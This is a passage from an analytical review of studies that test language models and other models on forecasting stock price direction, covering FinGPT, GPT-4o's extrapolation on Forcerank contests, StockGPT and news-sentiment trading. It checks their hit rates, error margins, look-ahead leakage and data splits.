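Taking every article from a dated feed avoids the search-ranking problem of the Nasdaq-100 study. However, FinGPT's weeks run from Sunday to Sunday, while the price history ends with Friday's close. If the researchers measured the next week's return from that close, as the Apple example suggests, news from Friday evening or Saturday could help "forecast" a jump at Monday's opening that nobody could have traded on. The effect is probably small because there is less company news at weekends.

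The fundamentals enter the prompt three weeks after the company publishes its quarterly report. This delay protects against look-ahead leakage, because data services sometimes list figures under the last day of the quarter, weeks before investors could read them. It also makes the figures less useful, because the market has had three weeks to react to them. In the Apple example, from the week ending 12 November 2023, the fundamentals section is empty, although Apple had published its results on 2 November. For that week at least, the model had only news and prices.

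### Three hit rates from 380 forecasts

Liang and colleagues tested the three versions on 380 forecasts for 20 companies in several sectors. The margins in the table come from the formulas for the standard error and the effective sample size, where r is the correlation between the outcomes of different stocks in the same week.

| Version | Hit rate | Correct forecasts | Margin if independent | Margin if r = 0.2 |
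|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.0% | 209 | ±5.0 | ±11.0 |
| With daily prices | 59.2% | 225 | ±4.9 | ±10.8 |
| With daily prices and clustered news | 63.0% | 239 or 240 | ±4.9 | ±10.6 |

The last hit rate must be rounded, since 239 correct forecasts would give 62.9% and 240 would give 63.2%. The abstract reports an 8% improvement over the baseline, meaning 8 percentage points.

The "Long term" and "Short term" columns in the paper's results table show how often the phrases "long-term" and "short-term" occur in the model's analyses, not hit rates at different horizons. With daily prices and the new instruction, the figure for "long-term" rose from 15.0% to 69.8%, and that for "short-term" from 7.5% to 56.6%. Liang and colleagues suggest that this attention to timing may account for the higher hit rate. But the instruction told the model to distinguish short-term from long-term effects,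 so the change shows only that the model followed it. When they added clustered news, both phrases became less common while the hit rate rose. The percentages can't come from all 380 forecasts, because no whole number out of 380 rounds to 69.8%. All four figures for the two improved versions would fit a sample of 53 analyses.

The 380 forecasts cover 20 companies for an average of 19 weeks each, which is a very short test. If the forecasts were independent, the true hit rate of the best version would probably be between 58% and 68%. With a correlation of 0.2 between stocks, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 380 forecasts are equivalent to about 79 independent ones and the range widens to between 52% and 74%. This wider range is cautious, because a mix of forecast rises and falls would narrow it, but the paper doesn't report how often the model forecast a rise.

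The paper also doesn't list the 20 companies or report how often their shares rose. It gives test dates only for the aircraft maker Boeing, whose 19 weeks began between 26 May and 29 September 2024. The other companies probably had the same weeks, since 19 weeks for each of 20 companies gives the total of 380. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the model's training data before fine-tuning can't have covered the outcomes of those weeks, which makes the test better protected against recall than most. However, the paper gives no dates for the fine-tuning data. If they included some of the same weeks for other companies, the model could have learned which way the whole market moved.

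The missing base rate matters more here than it did for the Nasdaq-100 study, because the hit rate is lower and the market was rising. The S&P 500 rose in 12 of the 19 weeks that began between those dates, so always forecasting a rise in the index would have been right 63.2% of the time. The base rate for single stocks was probably lower. A stock that gained 8% over the period, as the index did, would rise in about 54% of weeks if its weekly moves had a standard deviation of 4%. The best version beats that baseline by about 9 points, less than the wider margin of 10.6.

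A real advantage would not take long to confirm. With 20 companies and a correlation of 0.2, a true hit rate of 63% would be 1.96 standard errors above a base rate of 54% after about 27 weeks. More than two years have passed since the test ended, so anyone with the trained model could now run a test several times as long.

### The Boeing case

Liang and colleagues illustrate what news clustering adds with Boeing, where the version with clustering had a hit rate of 63.2%, compared with 52.6% for the version with daily prices only. Over 19 weeks, that is 12 correct forecasts against 10. Coin flips would get at least 12 of 19 right about 18% of the time, so they would probably do this well on three or four of 20 companies.

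The paper also reports that the version with clustering was right and the other wrong in 7 weeks. The totals imply that the opposite happened in 5 weeks, and that both versions were right in 5 others and both wrong in 2. If clustering did not affect forecast quality, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur 77% of the time.

The two versions forecast opposite directions for Boeing in 12 of 19 weeks, even though they used the same base model. Two sets of coin flips would disagree in nine or ten of those weeks on average. Boeing may be unusual, but this suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how the researchers present the information.

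Such frequent disagreement also makes it harder to tell the versions apart in the full test. If they disagreed equally often for all 20 companies, about 240 of the 380 forecasts would differ, and the standard error of the difference between their hit rates would be about 4 points, roughly the size of the 3.8-point gain from clustering. If the baseline and the best version disagreed as often, the 8-point gain between them would be about two standard errors, without allowing for stocks moving together.

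Liang and colleagues suggest that clustering helps when coherent clusters contain enough of the week's articles. In the 7 weeks when only the version with clustering was right, the share was mostly above half. The forecasts got worse when it fell below 40%. This is plausible, but they found both thresholds in the same few weeks that they use to support them. Boeing had an average of 93 articles a week, and coherent clusters contained 41% of them over the whole period and less than 40% in 9 of the 19 weeks. For the week of 26 May, the program found only two clusters among 74 articles, neither of them coherent, so by the researchers' rules the prompt would have contained two articles.

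### Tests by other people

The foundation has published a set of weekly examples for the Dow companies from May 2023 to May 2024, which lets others repeat the training. In *FinGPT-Forecaster*, korra141, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, did this with Llama 2 and Llama 3. GPT-4 had written the answers in the data set, and korra141 used 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. The fine-tuned Llama 3 got the direction right 61.2% of the time, and the fine-tuned Llama 2 51.0%. ARIMA, a standard statistical model for number series, scored 51.1%, and always guessing the more common direction would have scored 50.4%.

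korra141's result of 61.2% is only weak support for Liang and colleagues because the sample is tiny. korra141 describes evaluating on 50 randomly chosen test examples, and the two fine-tuned scores match 30 and 25 correct answers out of 49. The margin of error on 30 out of 49 is ±13.6 points even if the cases are independent. GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 35.1%. If that reflected a real pattern, reversing its predictions would have been right about 65% of the time. It is more likely that the sample was too small or that answers in the wrong format counted as errors. korra141 also doesn't say whether the test weeks came after the training weeks, so the market's direction could have leaked into training here too.

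korra141 also measured how far the forecasts were from the actual price changes. The mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, was 7.27 for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and 7.12 for simply forecasting no change every week. So even the best of these models was slightly worse than no forecast at all at predicting the size of the move.

Djagba and Odinakachukwu (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications*, tested the released Forecaster based on Llama 2. Their paper mentions no connection to the FinGPT project. They used three older datasets of news or social media posts that other researchers built for forecasting the next day's price move. *FinBen* (2024), a set of financial tests for LLMs, reports results for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, on the same three datasets.

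| Collection | FinGPT-Forecaster | GPT-4 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 48.5% | 52% | 52% |
| CIKM18 | 47.0% | 57% | 53% |
| BigData22 | 52.8% | 54% | 53% |

The Forecaster did worse than logistic regression on two of the collections and about the same on the third. Logistic regression showed almost no skill, with a Matthews correlation between −0.04 and 0.04 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect forecasting).

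This doesn't settle whether the Forecaster can predict a week ahead. It was trained to write a long answer about the next week from a prompt with a company profile, prices, news and ratios, whereas Djagba and Odinakachukwu gave it short texts and looked for "up" or "down" in the reply. There may also be a mistake in the data, because the link they give for CIKM18 leads to a dataset for summarising earnings calls.

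They also found that the Forecaster followed rising prices better than falling ones on all three datasets, and they suggest that unbalanced training data may be one cause. That would fit a model trained on a single year of data from 30 large US companies. The AI4Finance Foundation last updated the Dow 30 Forecaster in June 2024, even though the project's main argument for cheap fine-tuning is that it allows monthly or weekly updates. The downloadable version may well still have the bias.

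## Forecasting next week from past returns alone

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only past returns and asked it to forecast the following week. People had already made the same forecasts, which allows a direct comparison. The Nasdaq-100 and FinGPT studies gave their models news and prices together, so their hit rates can't show how an LLM uses prices alone.

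### The Forcerank contests

Forcerank was a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the next week. Chen and colleagues studied contests from February 2016 to December 2017, which covered 200 stocks and had about 12 participants each. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o a grid of 12 weekly returns for the ten stocks and asked it to rank them. They removed company names and dates so that the model couldn't recall the outcomes. The December 2025 version of the paper reports 1,283 contests, while a February 2025 version gives 1,379 in its introduction and 1,283 in its data section.

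The researchers then estimated how strongly each past week's return affected a stock's place in the ranking. The table shows the effect of a return 10 percentage points higher in a given week. The last column shows how that higher return was related to the stock's actual return in the forecast week.

| Week of the higher return | Places gained, people | Places gained, GPT-4o | Actual return next week, in points |
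|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 1.26 | 3.88 | +0.12 |
| 2 weeks back | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| 3 weeks back | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| 4 weeks back | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| 5 weeks back | 0.23 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| 6 weeks back | 0.23 | 0.21 | +0.31 |
| 7 weeks back | 0.15 | −0.04 | +0.53 |
| 8 weeks back | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| 9 weeks back | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| 10 weeks back | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
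| 11 weeks back | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| 12 weeks back | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.18 |

Both people and GPT-4o relied most on the latest week's returns when ranking stocks, but GPT-4o nearly copied them. A stock one place higher in last week's returns was, on average, 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's ranking and 0.30 places higher in people's. Part of this gap arises because people also knew which companies they were ranking. People reacted more strongly to last week's falls than to its rises, while GPT-4o reacted slightly more to rises.

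### What extrapolation costs

Investors often extrapolate, meaning they expect a recent trend to continue, and LLMs probably learn to do the same from what people write about markets. This is a bad way to forecast one week ahead, because studies since 1990 have found that stocks with high returns over the past week or month tend to do slightly worse over the next week or month. One common explanation is that a large seller pushes a price down for a few days, and the price recovers when the selling stops.

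In the Forcerank sample, this reversal appeared only at some lags. Returns from two to four weeks back were negatively related to next week's return, but those from six and seven weeks back were positively related. Last week's return had no reliable link to next week's. GPT-4o's main mistake was therefore to base its ranking almost entirely on last week's return, which was nearly useless for forecasting.

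The loss of accuracy was small. In the February 2025 version, each place higher in GPT-4o's ranking went with a return 0.12 basis points a day lower over the next week, or 0.41 after adjusting for company size and other characteristics. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Given how much weekly returns varied, they correspond to hit rates of roughly 49.9% and 49.6% in predicting whether a stock would beat the others. When the researchers supplied 24 weeks of returns, the adjusted relationship was significantly negative, equivalent to a hit rate of about 49.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human writing can make a model predict the opposite of what happens. Their evidence more clearly shows that the forecasts had no value, since even reversing the rankings would have been right only about 51% of the time.

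GPT-4o's emphasis on the latest return was stable across several tests. The researchers built new contests from 2024 returns, after GPT-4o's training cutoff, and found that it put about the same weight on the latest week as in 2023. The pattern stayed the same when they relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow. They also simulated monthly market returns and asked GPT-4o for the market's direction over six months. In some series, rises and falls tended to alternate, so the past returns gave reason to expect reversals. GPT-4o still put nearly as much weight on the latest month in these series as in those where trends persisted (5.9 against 6.6).

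In the same kind of market forecast on real data, the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with GPT-4o's. Newer models have replaced all four and may behave differently.

GPT-4o can define extrapolation bias and summarise the research on reversals when asked, but this did little for its forecasts. Telling it to avoid human biases slightly raised the weight it put on the latest month. The best prompt, which described a study's findings on investors' extrapolation, reduced that weight by about a third.

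### Expected returns and confidence intervals

Chen and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts. They gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for a random stock and asked for next month's expected return, with a low and a high value that should enclose the outcome 80% of the time. In 485 usable cases, the range contained the outcome 69.3% of the time. A range taken directly from the stock's past returns did better, at 78.0%. Outcomes were above GPT-4o's high value in 19.3% of cases and below its low value in 11.4%.

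The February 2025 version used a much larger sample of 10,000 cases, and GPT-4o's ranges contained 76.5% of the outcomes. The researchers later cut the sample so they could run more variations of the test. The larger sample is more reliable, so the ranges are probably only a little too narrow. Company finance chiefs did far worse in an older survey about the whole market, where their 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

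GPT-4o's expected returns are a bigger problem for direction forecasts. They averaged 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% in the histories it received and 1.12% in the months that followed. Fewer than 1% were negative, so using them to forecast direction would be almost the same as always predicting a rise. That would have been right only about half the time in the larger sample, where the median actual return was 0.00%.

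GPT-4o's forecasts of next month's return were 1.76 percentage points higher when the researchers showed it a bar chart of past returns than when they showed it the same history as a price line. That difference is larger than the average monthly return.

### StockGPT: a model trained on returns

An LLM applies patterns it learned from text to a list of returns. Mai (2024) avoided this in *StockGPT* by training a model from scratch on returns alone. The model has the same type of architecture as ChatGPT but only 0.93 million parameters, and Mai trained it on a laptop.

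Mai sorted daily returns into intervals half a percentage point wide and gave each interval a token. This produced 402 tokens, compared with 12 weekly codes in the Nasdaq-100 study. For example, returns of −2.4%, 0%, 0%, 5% and 4.8% become 196, 200, 200, 210 and 210. The model takes 256 days of tokens, about a year, as input and assigns a probability to each possible token for the next day. The forecast is the average of the interval midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. The training data ended in 2000 and the test ran from 2001 to 2023, so the model can't have memorised the outcomes.

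Mai tested the forecasts by buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts each day and betting against the 10% with the lowest. This earned 119% a year before trading costs, but the result depends heavily on which stocks the portfolio includes. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its volatility, so higher is better.

| Portfolio | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
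| All stocks | 230% | 10 |
| Without the smallest 10% (main result) | 119% | 6.5 |
| Also without stocks under $5 | 74% | 4.7 |
| Without the smallest 30% | 50% | 2.9 |
| Main result, larger companies weighted more | 27% | 1.0 |
| Main result, trading one day later | 26% | 1.7 |
| Larger companies weighted more, one day later | 5.8% | 0.2 |

The last result is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mai's explanation is that investors misprice small companies more often. Another likely cause is the gap between buying and selling prices, which is wide for rarely traded stocks. Suppose buyers offer $2.00 for a share and sellers ask for $2.04. If the last trade is at $2.04 one day and $2.00 the next, the recorded price falls 2%, and it often rises again when the next closing trade is at $2.04. A model trained on daily returns will learn this pattern, but nobody can profit from it, because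 buyers pay $2.04 and sellers get $2.00.

The one-day delay also matters because the main version forecasts from the closing price and then trades at that same price, which isn't possible in practice.

Mai reports correlations rather than hit rates. The forecast has a correlation of 0.11 with the next day's return and 0.06 with the return the day after that. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a hit rate of at most 53.5% for whether a stock beats the others. The 0.06 is probably too high, because Mai took the square root of the average share of variation explained, which is positive even on days when the forecasts point the wrong way. A forecast one point higher went with an actual return 0.50 points higher on the first day but only 0.09 points higher on the second. If the correlation fell in proportion, it would be about 0.02 on the second day, which corresponds to a hit rate of 50.6%.

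Mai's model has no weekly version, but Mai trained a second model to forecast the next 20 trading days. Its portfolio earned about 13% a year. That return barely changed without the smallest 30% of stocks and fell to about 10% without the smallest half, so it depends much less on tiny companies than the first model's return does.

StockGPT's daily portfolios tended to gain when a standard short-term reversal strategy gained, so the model had learned at least part of the pattern that GPT-4o gets wrong. After Mai adjusted for reversals and ten other known return patterns, the version that gives larger companies more weight still returned about 17% a year, though that figure is without the one-day delay.

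### Correcting extrapolation by fine-tuning

Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 talk by Green, one of the Forcerank researchers. According to the summary, better prompts failed to correct the bias, which suggests that the model itself has to be changed, for example by fine-tuning. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The training used LoRA, as the FinGPT project did, and cost a few hundred dollars.

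They first used artificial number series, for which a formula gives the best possible forecast. In series with no pattern, when Qwen raised its forecast by 1, the outcome fell 0.46 short of the new forecast on average. After fine-tuning on the correct forecasts, the shortfall was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

The second test used monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, from 2001 to 2011 for training and from 2016 to 2024 for testing. The prompts again contained only returns, without names or dates. Before fine-tuning, each extra point of return last month raised Qwen's forecast for next month by 0.39 points. Telling the model to act as a "sophisticated rational investor" raised this effect slightly to 0.43, while a warning that described extrapolation bias reduced it to 0.23. Fine-tuning on the returns that followed changed the effect to −0.12, so the model forecast reversals.

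That is in the right direction but probably goes too far, since the actual link in the test period was −0.05 and only weakly significant. Fine-tuning also raised the average forecast from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen forecast a fall of 2% or more in about a quarter of cases. Afterwards, at least three quarters of its forecasts were rises of 1% or more. Gao and colleagues measure the bias after removing each month's average, so their main result doesn't reflect this shift. The shift matters a lot for up-or-down forecasts because it moves the model towards always predicting a rise.

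Even a perfect correction would add little. A regression on past returns, fitted to the test period, explained only 0.7% of the variation in next month's returns after the researchers removed company and month averages. That corresponds to predicting the direction correctly about 52.7% of the time, and a model fitted without data from the test period would do worse.

### Adding news to past prices

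Past prices should make news more useful, because they show whether the market has already reacted to it. Liang and colleagues added daily prices to their FinGPT prompt for this reason, but the gain in hit rate was well within the margin of error.

Extrapolation can reduce this benefit. Good news and a price rise usually arrive in the same week, and a model that extrapolates may treat them as two separate reasons to forecast another rise, even though the first rise is mostly the market's response to the news. More information doesn't necessarily make a model extrapolate less. When Chen and colleagues added company fundamentals, market data or both to the Forcerank prompts, GPT-4o's weight on last week's return hardly changed, though they did not test adding news.

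Mai compares StockGPT with an earlier study whose news-based return forecasts earned 50% a year, less than half of StockGPT's main result. The two studies cover different periods, and StockGPT's figure also falls to 50% without the smallest 30% of stocks, so the comparison can't show whether prices or news are more useful. Zhang and Zhang point out that price-only models have the practical advantage of being able to forecast stocks with no recent news.

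Neither Yu and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues compared prompts containing only prices, only news, and both. Without such a test, there is a good case for using an ordinary statistical model for past returns, since it estimates their weights from data, and using the LLM only to read the text.

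## Scoring headlines and posts as good or bad for a stock

The most common way to use an LLM only to interpret text is to have it label each headline or post as good, bad or neutral for a stock. Researchers turn the labels into numbers, usually 1, −1 and 0, and combine them into one score per stock and day. For example, a company with two good headlines, one neutral and one bad on the same day has an average score of 0.25. Researchers then check whether stocks with higher scores earned higher returns afterwards.

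Published accuracies for this method range from about 50% to 80%, mainly because studies measure different things. Some report how often the labels match those of human readers. Others report how often the labels match price moves, but include moves that began before the news came out, which don't test a forecast.

### GPT-4 on 159,137 headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, last revised October 2025) is an unusually careful test. It uses 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. That period follows GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model's training data probably didn't include the outcomes. RavenPack, a news data company, supplied the publication times. The researchers dropped headlines that only reported a rise or fall in the share price, and stories that repeated news from the previous 90 days.

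The prompt had GPT-4 act as a financial expert and judge whether the headline was good or bad for the company's stock price "in the short term". GPT-4 answered YES, NO or UNKNOWN, scored as 1, −1 and 0, and added a one-sentence explanation. RavenPack's own software scored the December 2023 headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a higher price.

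About 82% of the headlines came out while the market was closed. For these, the researchers split the price move into the initial reaction, from the previous close to the next opening, and the drift, from that opening to the close. The table shows the result, before trading costs, of buying the good-news stocks and betting against the bad-news stocks each day.

| | Initial reaction | Drift |
|---|---|---|
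| Days with a gain | 93.3% | 58.1% |
| Average gain per day | 3.06% | 0.34% |
| Part from good-news stocks | 1.27% | 0.08% |
| Part from bad-news stocks | 1.79% | 0.26% |

A trader would have to buy before the news came out to earn the initial reaction. The 93.3% therefore shows that GPT-4 interprets headlines much as investors do, but only the drift after that reaction tests whether the model can forecast.

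Both percentages are shares of days, while hit rates elsewhere in the literature are usually shares of single forecasts. The strategy held an average of 69 good-news stocks and 20 bad-news stocks per day. Much of the luck in individual positions cancels out, so the total is positive more often than a single forecast is right. Following GPT-4's label on one headline gained an average of 9.3 basis points from market open to close. If a stock's moves over those hours have a standard deviation of 3%, that implies a hit rate of about 51%. The edge is small but probably real, since the margin of error on 58.1% over 670 trading days is ±3.7 points.

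The drift was strongest for small companies. For most stocks, a good label rather than a neutral one was associated with a return 0.09 percentage points higher over the day. For companies smaller than 80% of those on the New York Stock Exchange, the difference was 0.49 points. Drift was also stronger after bad news than after good news, except among the largest third of companies, where there was none after bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute both patterns to the cost of trading on them. Few professional traders trade very small companies, and betting against a stock is expensive and sometimes restricted.

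Results also varied by type of news. Trading on GPT-4's label gained 26 basis points of drift after headlines about insiders' share trades and 22 after dividend announcements. Headlines about earnings and clinical trials had by far the largest initial reactions, above 300 basis points, but no reliable drift, apparently because prices had already adjusted to the most important news by the opening.

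A model can understand a headline well and still forecast the drift poorly. FinBERT, a much smaller language model trained on financial text, got the initial reaction right on 90% of days but the drift on only 48%. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on the initial reaction and got the drift right on 56% of days. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that larger models forecast better. Average returns support this more clearly than hit rates do, because GPT-3.5's 56% and GPT-4's 58% are too close to tell apart over 670 days. A simple statistical model fitted to OpenAI's embeddings of the headlines had a slightly higher hit rate than GPT-4, 59.9%, though trading on its forecasts earned less per day.

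### What remains for a one-week forecast

The drift fades within days. For headlines released outside trading hours, the strategy gained 34 basis points on the first trading day and 19 on the second. Its gains over the next three days were indistinguishable from zero.

This leaves little drift to predict at Friday's close. The drift from Monday-to-Thursday news is over by then. The gap between good-news and bad-news stocks still widens by 19 basis points on the second day for Friday morning's headlines, and by about 30 for headlines from Friday's trading hours. Each side moves by about half as much. For a stock whose weekly moves have a standard deviation of 5%, a 15-basis-point advantage gives a hit rate of about 51%. This estimate is consistent with Wang's near-zero correlation between news scores and five-day returns.

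Weekend news comes too late for a forecast at Friday's close, and including it would risk the same leak as FinGPT's Sunday-to-Sunday weeks.

The edge may also have shrunk over time. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that more investors were using LLMs to read news, which would make prices adjust sooner. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 for a full year of data and about 1.5 for five months, so only the fall from the earliest figures is clear. Even over the whole period, trading costs of 20 basis points for each purchase and sale would have eliminated the profit.

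### ACL18, CIKM18 and BigData22

Before LLMs, computer scientists usually tested direction forecasts on three collections of Twitter posts and daily prices, each named after the conference and year in which it appeared. Djagba and Odinakachukwu used the same three to test the FinGPT Forecaster, referring to ACL18 as StockNet. In *The Wall Street Neophyte*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on all three by giving it ten days of prices and posts about a stock and asking whether the price would rise or fall on the next trading day.

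| | ACL18 | CIKM18 | BigData22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 87 | 38 | 50 |
| Posts | 106,271 | 955,788 | 272,762 |
| Period | 2014–2015 | 2017 | July 2019 – June 2020 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 50.4% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 51.3% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression on prices | 52.2% | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Best specialised model | 58.7% | 55.9% | 54.8% |

ChatGPT's Matthews correlation on CIKM18 was only 0.011, although its 55.4% hit rate looks competitive. If rises and falls were equally common and the model forecast each equally often, the correlation would equal twice the hit rate minus one, or about 0.11. The much lower figure suggests that one outcome was more common in the test and that ChatGPT forecast it more often. On BigData22, its correlation was slightly negative despite a hit rate of 53.1%.

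Xie and colleagues report that adding posts to the price data helped in most cases. The zero-shot hit rate rose by 6.6 points on CIKM18 and 2.5 on BigData22, and fell by 1.3 on ACL18. But the Matthews correlations stayed close to zero with or without posts, so the gains probably come from a change in how often ChatGPT answered "Rise".

The collections also make the task easier than real forecasting by leaving out days with small price moves, which no forecaster can identify in advance. A day counts as a rise only if the price gained more than 0.55%, and as a fall only if it lost more than 0.5%. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a method that is right on 54% of all days would be right on about 55% of the days that remain. All three collections predate ChatGPT's training cutoff, so they can't serve as live tests.

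### Ploutos: five days of posts, one day ahead

*Ploutos* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the highest hit rates on these collections. The system, built at Microsoft from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, reads the past five days of posts about a stock and forecasts the next day's direction. One part analyzes the posts and another analyzes price indicators such as moving averages. A final model combines the two and writes arguments for a rise and for a fall before making the forecast.

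The researchers also tested the parts separately on ACL18, which shows how much the labels contribute.

| Version | Hit rate on ACL18 |
|---|---|
| Average of good, bad and neutral labels | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 trained on posts and the price moves that followed | 57.4% |
| Both text methods together | 58.1% |
| Price indicators only | 59.6% |
| Posts and price indicators | 60.4% |
| Full system, with written arguments | 61.2% |

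Plain sentiment labels were barely better than guessing. Training the model on actual price moves raised accuracy by about four points, which suggests that the words that move a price differ from those that sound positive. Adding posts to the price indicators raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The last step, using explanations that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the outcome, as in the FinGPT study, added another 0.8 points.

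The test covers October to December 2015, or about 64 trading days. With a correlation of 0.2 between stocks, the margin on 61.2% is about ±5.5 points, too wide to rank the last four versions. That margin doesn't explain why price indicators alone reached 59.6%. StockGPT, trained on far more price data, had a next-day correlation equivalent to an accuracy of at most 53.5%. A test on later years would show whether the pattern in these prices lasted.

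The full system was 59.9% accurate on CIKM18, but its Matthews correlation was only 0.064. The same accuracy on balanced data would give a correlation of about 0.20. GPT-4 without training was 57.4% accurate on CIKM18, with a correlation of 0.034, so a forecaster with hardly any skill could come close to the full system's accuracy.

### 74.4% over three days

*Sentiment trading with large language models* (Kirtac and Germano, 2024) reports much higher accuracy. Kirtac and Germano used 965,375 news articles about US companies from January 2010 to June 2023, and fine-tuned two language models to predict from an article whether the company's stock would beat the market over three days. OPT, an open model from Meta with 2.7 billion parameters, was right 74.4% of the time, and BERT, an older model from Google, was right 72.5% of the time.

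The three-day window starts on the day of publication. Daily returns normally run from one close to the next, so the window opens at the close before the article appeared. It therefore includes the initial reaction, which Lopez-Lira and Tang treated separately because nobody can trade on it.

The first day alone can account for a figure of this size. Suppose the three daily returns are independent and equally volatile, and a reader knows only whether the first was positive or negative. The first day's return has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with the three-day total. By the formula that links correlations to hit rates, the reader will get the direction of the total right 70% of the time without forecasting anything. If the publication day is twice as volatile as the other two, which is plausible on a day with news, the figure is 80%. Many articles, though not all, reveal the first day's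 direction.

These three headlines about Harrow Foods, an invented company, show how that happens. All are from the same Tuesday, when the stock closed at $45.50, down from $50 on Monday.

| Time | Headline | What it reveals about a window that starts at Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | Harrow Foods cuts its profit forecast | The cause of a fall at the opening |
| 11:00 | Harrow Foods shares tumble after profit warning | The direction of the first day's move |
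| 16:30 | Harrow Foods ends the day down 9% | The direction and the size |

A model can label the 11:00 headline without any knowledge of finance, because it only has to learn that "tumble" goes with a negative label. If the window started at the first opening after publication, the fall would already have happened, and the model would have to work out whether it was likely to continue. Wang's rule for trading on earnings headlines lost all its profit when the test switched to real publication times.

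Lopez-Lira and Tang removed headlines that only reported a price move. Kirtac and Germano describe filters for articles that cover several stocks or closely repeat earlier ones, but no filter for reports of price moves. Posts can also report price moves. For example, one Twitter message in the prompt that Xie and colleagues print says that shares of the utility PPL had dropped by 3.05%. Such a message is harmless when the forecast is for the next day, but it gives away the answer when the forecast window includes the day of the message.

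Some of the statistics in the paper are also impossible. It gives a standard deviation of 0.18% for daily returns that range from −65% to 237%, although the largest return alone would push it above 0.24%. It also gives a method that counts positive and negative words from a financial dictionary an overall accuracy of 50.1%, which should lie between its accuracies on actual rises (51.3%) and actual falls (52.2%). These errors are a reason to wait for a replication, though they don't show that the 74.4% is wrong.

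### One event on both sides of a random split

Kirtac and Germano chose 20% of their articles at random for the test and trained on articles from the same years. News articles come in groups, so a random split can put related articles in both the training and test sets. Random splits are standard for tasks such as sorting photographs, where the pictures are unrelated to one another.

Harrow's profit warning might produce six articles, with "Harrow Foods cuts its profit forecast" in the training set and "Harrow Foods warns on profit as costs rise" in the test set. Both cover the same days, so they have the same label. The model can learn to associate a Harrow profit warning with a fall, then apply this to the test article. In real forecasting, it would have no such example because the outcome would not yet be known.

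This is almost certain to happen when most articles are in the training set. The split that Kirtac and Germano describe would put about 64% of articles there, leaving a 0.36⁵, or 0.6%, chance that all five of the other Harrow articles fall outside it. However, they report a training set of only 193,070 articles, or 20% of the total, which raises that chance to 33%. They removed articles that closely resembled recent ones, but two reporters can describe the same event in quite different words.

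The random split probably explains little of the 74.4%, though. Kirtac and Germano also tested FinBERT, which scored 72.2%. They did not train it on these returns, so the split could not have raised its score. Most of the accuracy more likely comes from the publication day.

The split is a bigger problem for their other results. They used all 965,375 articles, including the ones in OPT's training set, to measure how well its scores predict the next day's return. The training labels cover the publication day and the two days after it, so they include the return that the scores are supposed to predict. Their trading test has a similar problem. They report a gain of 355% from August 2021 to July 2023 but don't describe a separate model trained only on articles from before that period.

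FinBERT's scores again provide cleaner evidence. An article with the best possible score was associated with a next-day return 0.18 percentage points higher than an article with the worst. This difference is close to the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found for GPT-4, and it is also small compared with a stock's ordinary daily moves.

Zhang and Zhang recommend keeping all texts about one event in the same part of the split and testing only on dates after the training data. With a three-day return window, researchers should also leave a gap of at least three days between the training and test periods. Otherwise the last training labels will contain returns from the first days of the test.

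### 75% to 80% agreement with human readers

*Impact of LLMs News Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction* (Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) reports accuracies of 75% and about 80% in its abstract. These are the shares of headlines for which a model's label matched the one in SEntFiN, a collection of over 10,700 headlines already labelled as positive, negative or neutral. They don't measure how well the models predict stock prices, and SEntFiN can't be used to test that because it gives no dates or stocks. The best single model was DeBERTa, a general language model of the same type as BERT, with 75.2%. A small statistical model that combined the labels of DeBERTa, FinBERT and RoBERTa reached 79.1%.

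The researchers tested price forecasts separately, on Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Tesla. They collected over 96,000 news items from March 2022 to April 2025, added up the labels for each day, and gave these totals to four forecasting models along with prices and trading volumes. The models predicted whether a stock would rise or fall from one close to the next. They were trained on the first 70% of the period and tested on the last 20%, so the split was not random.

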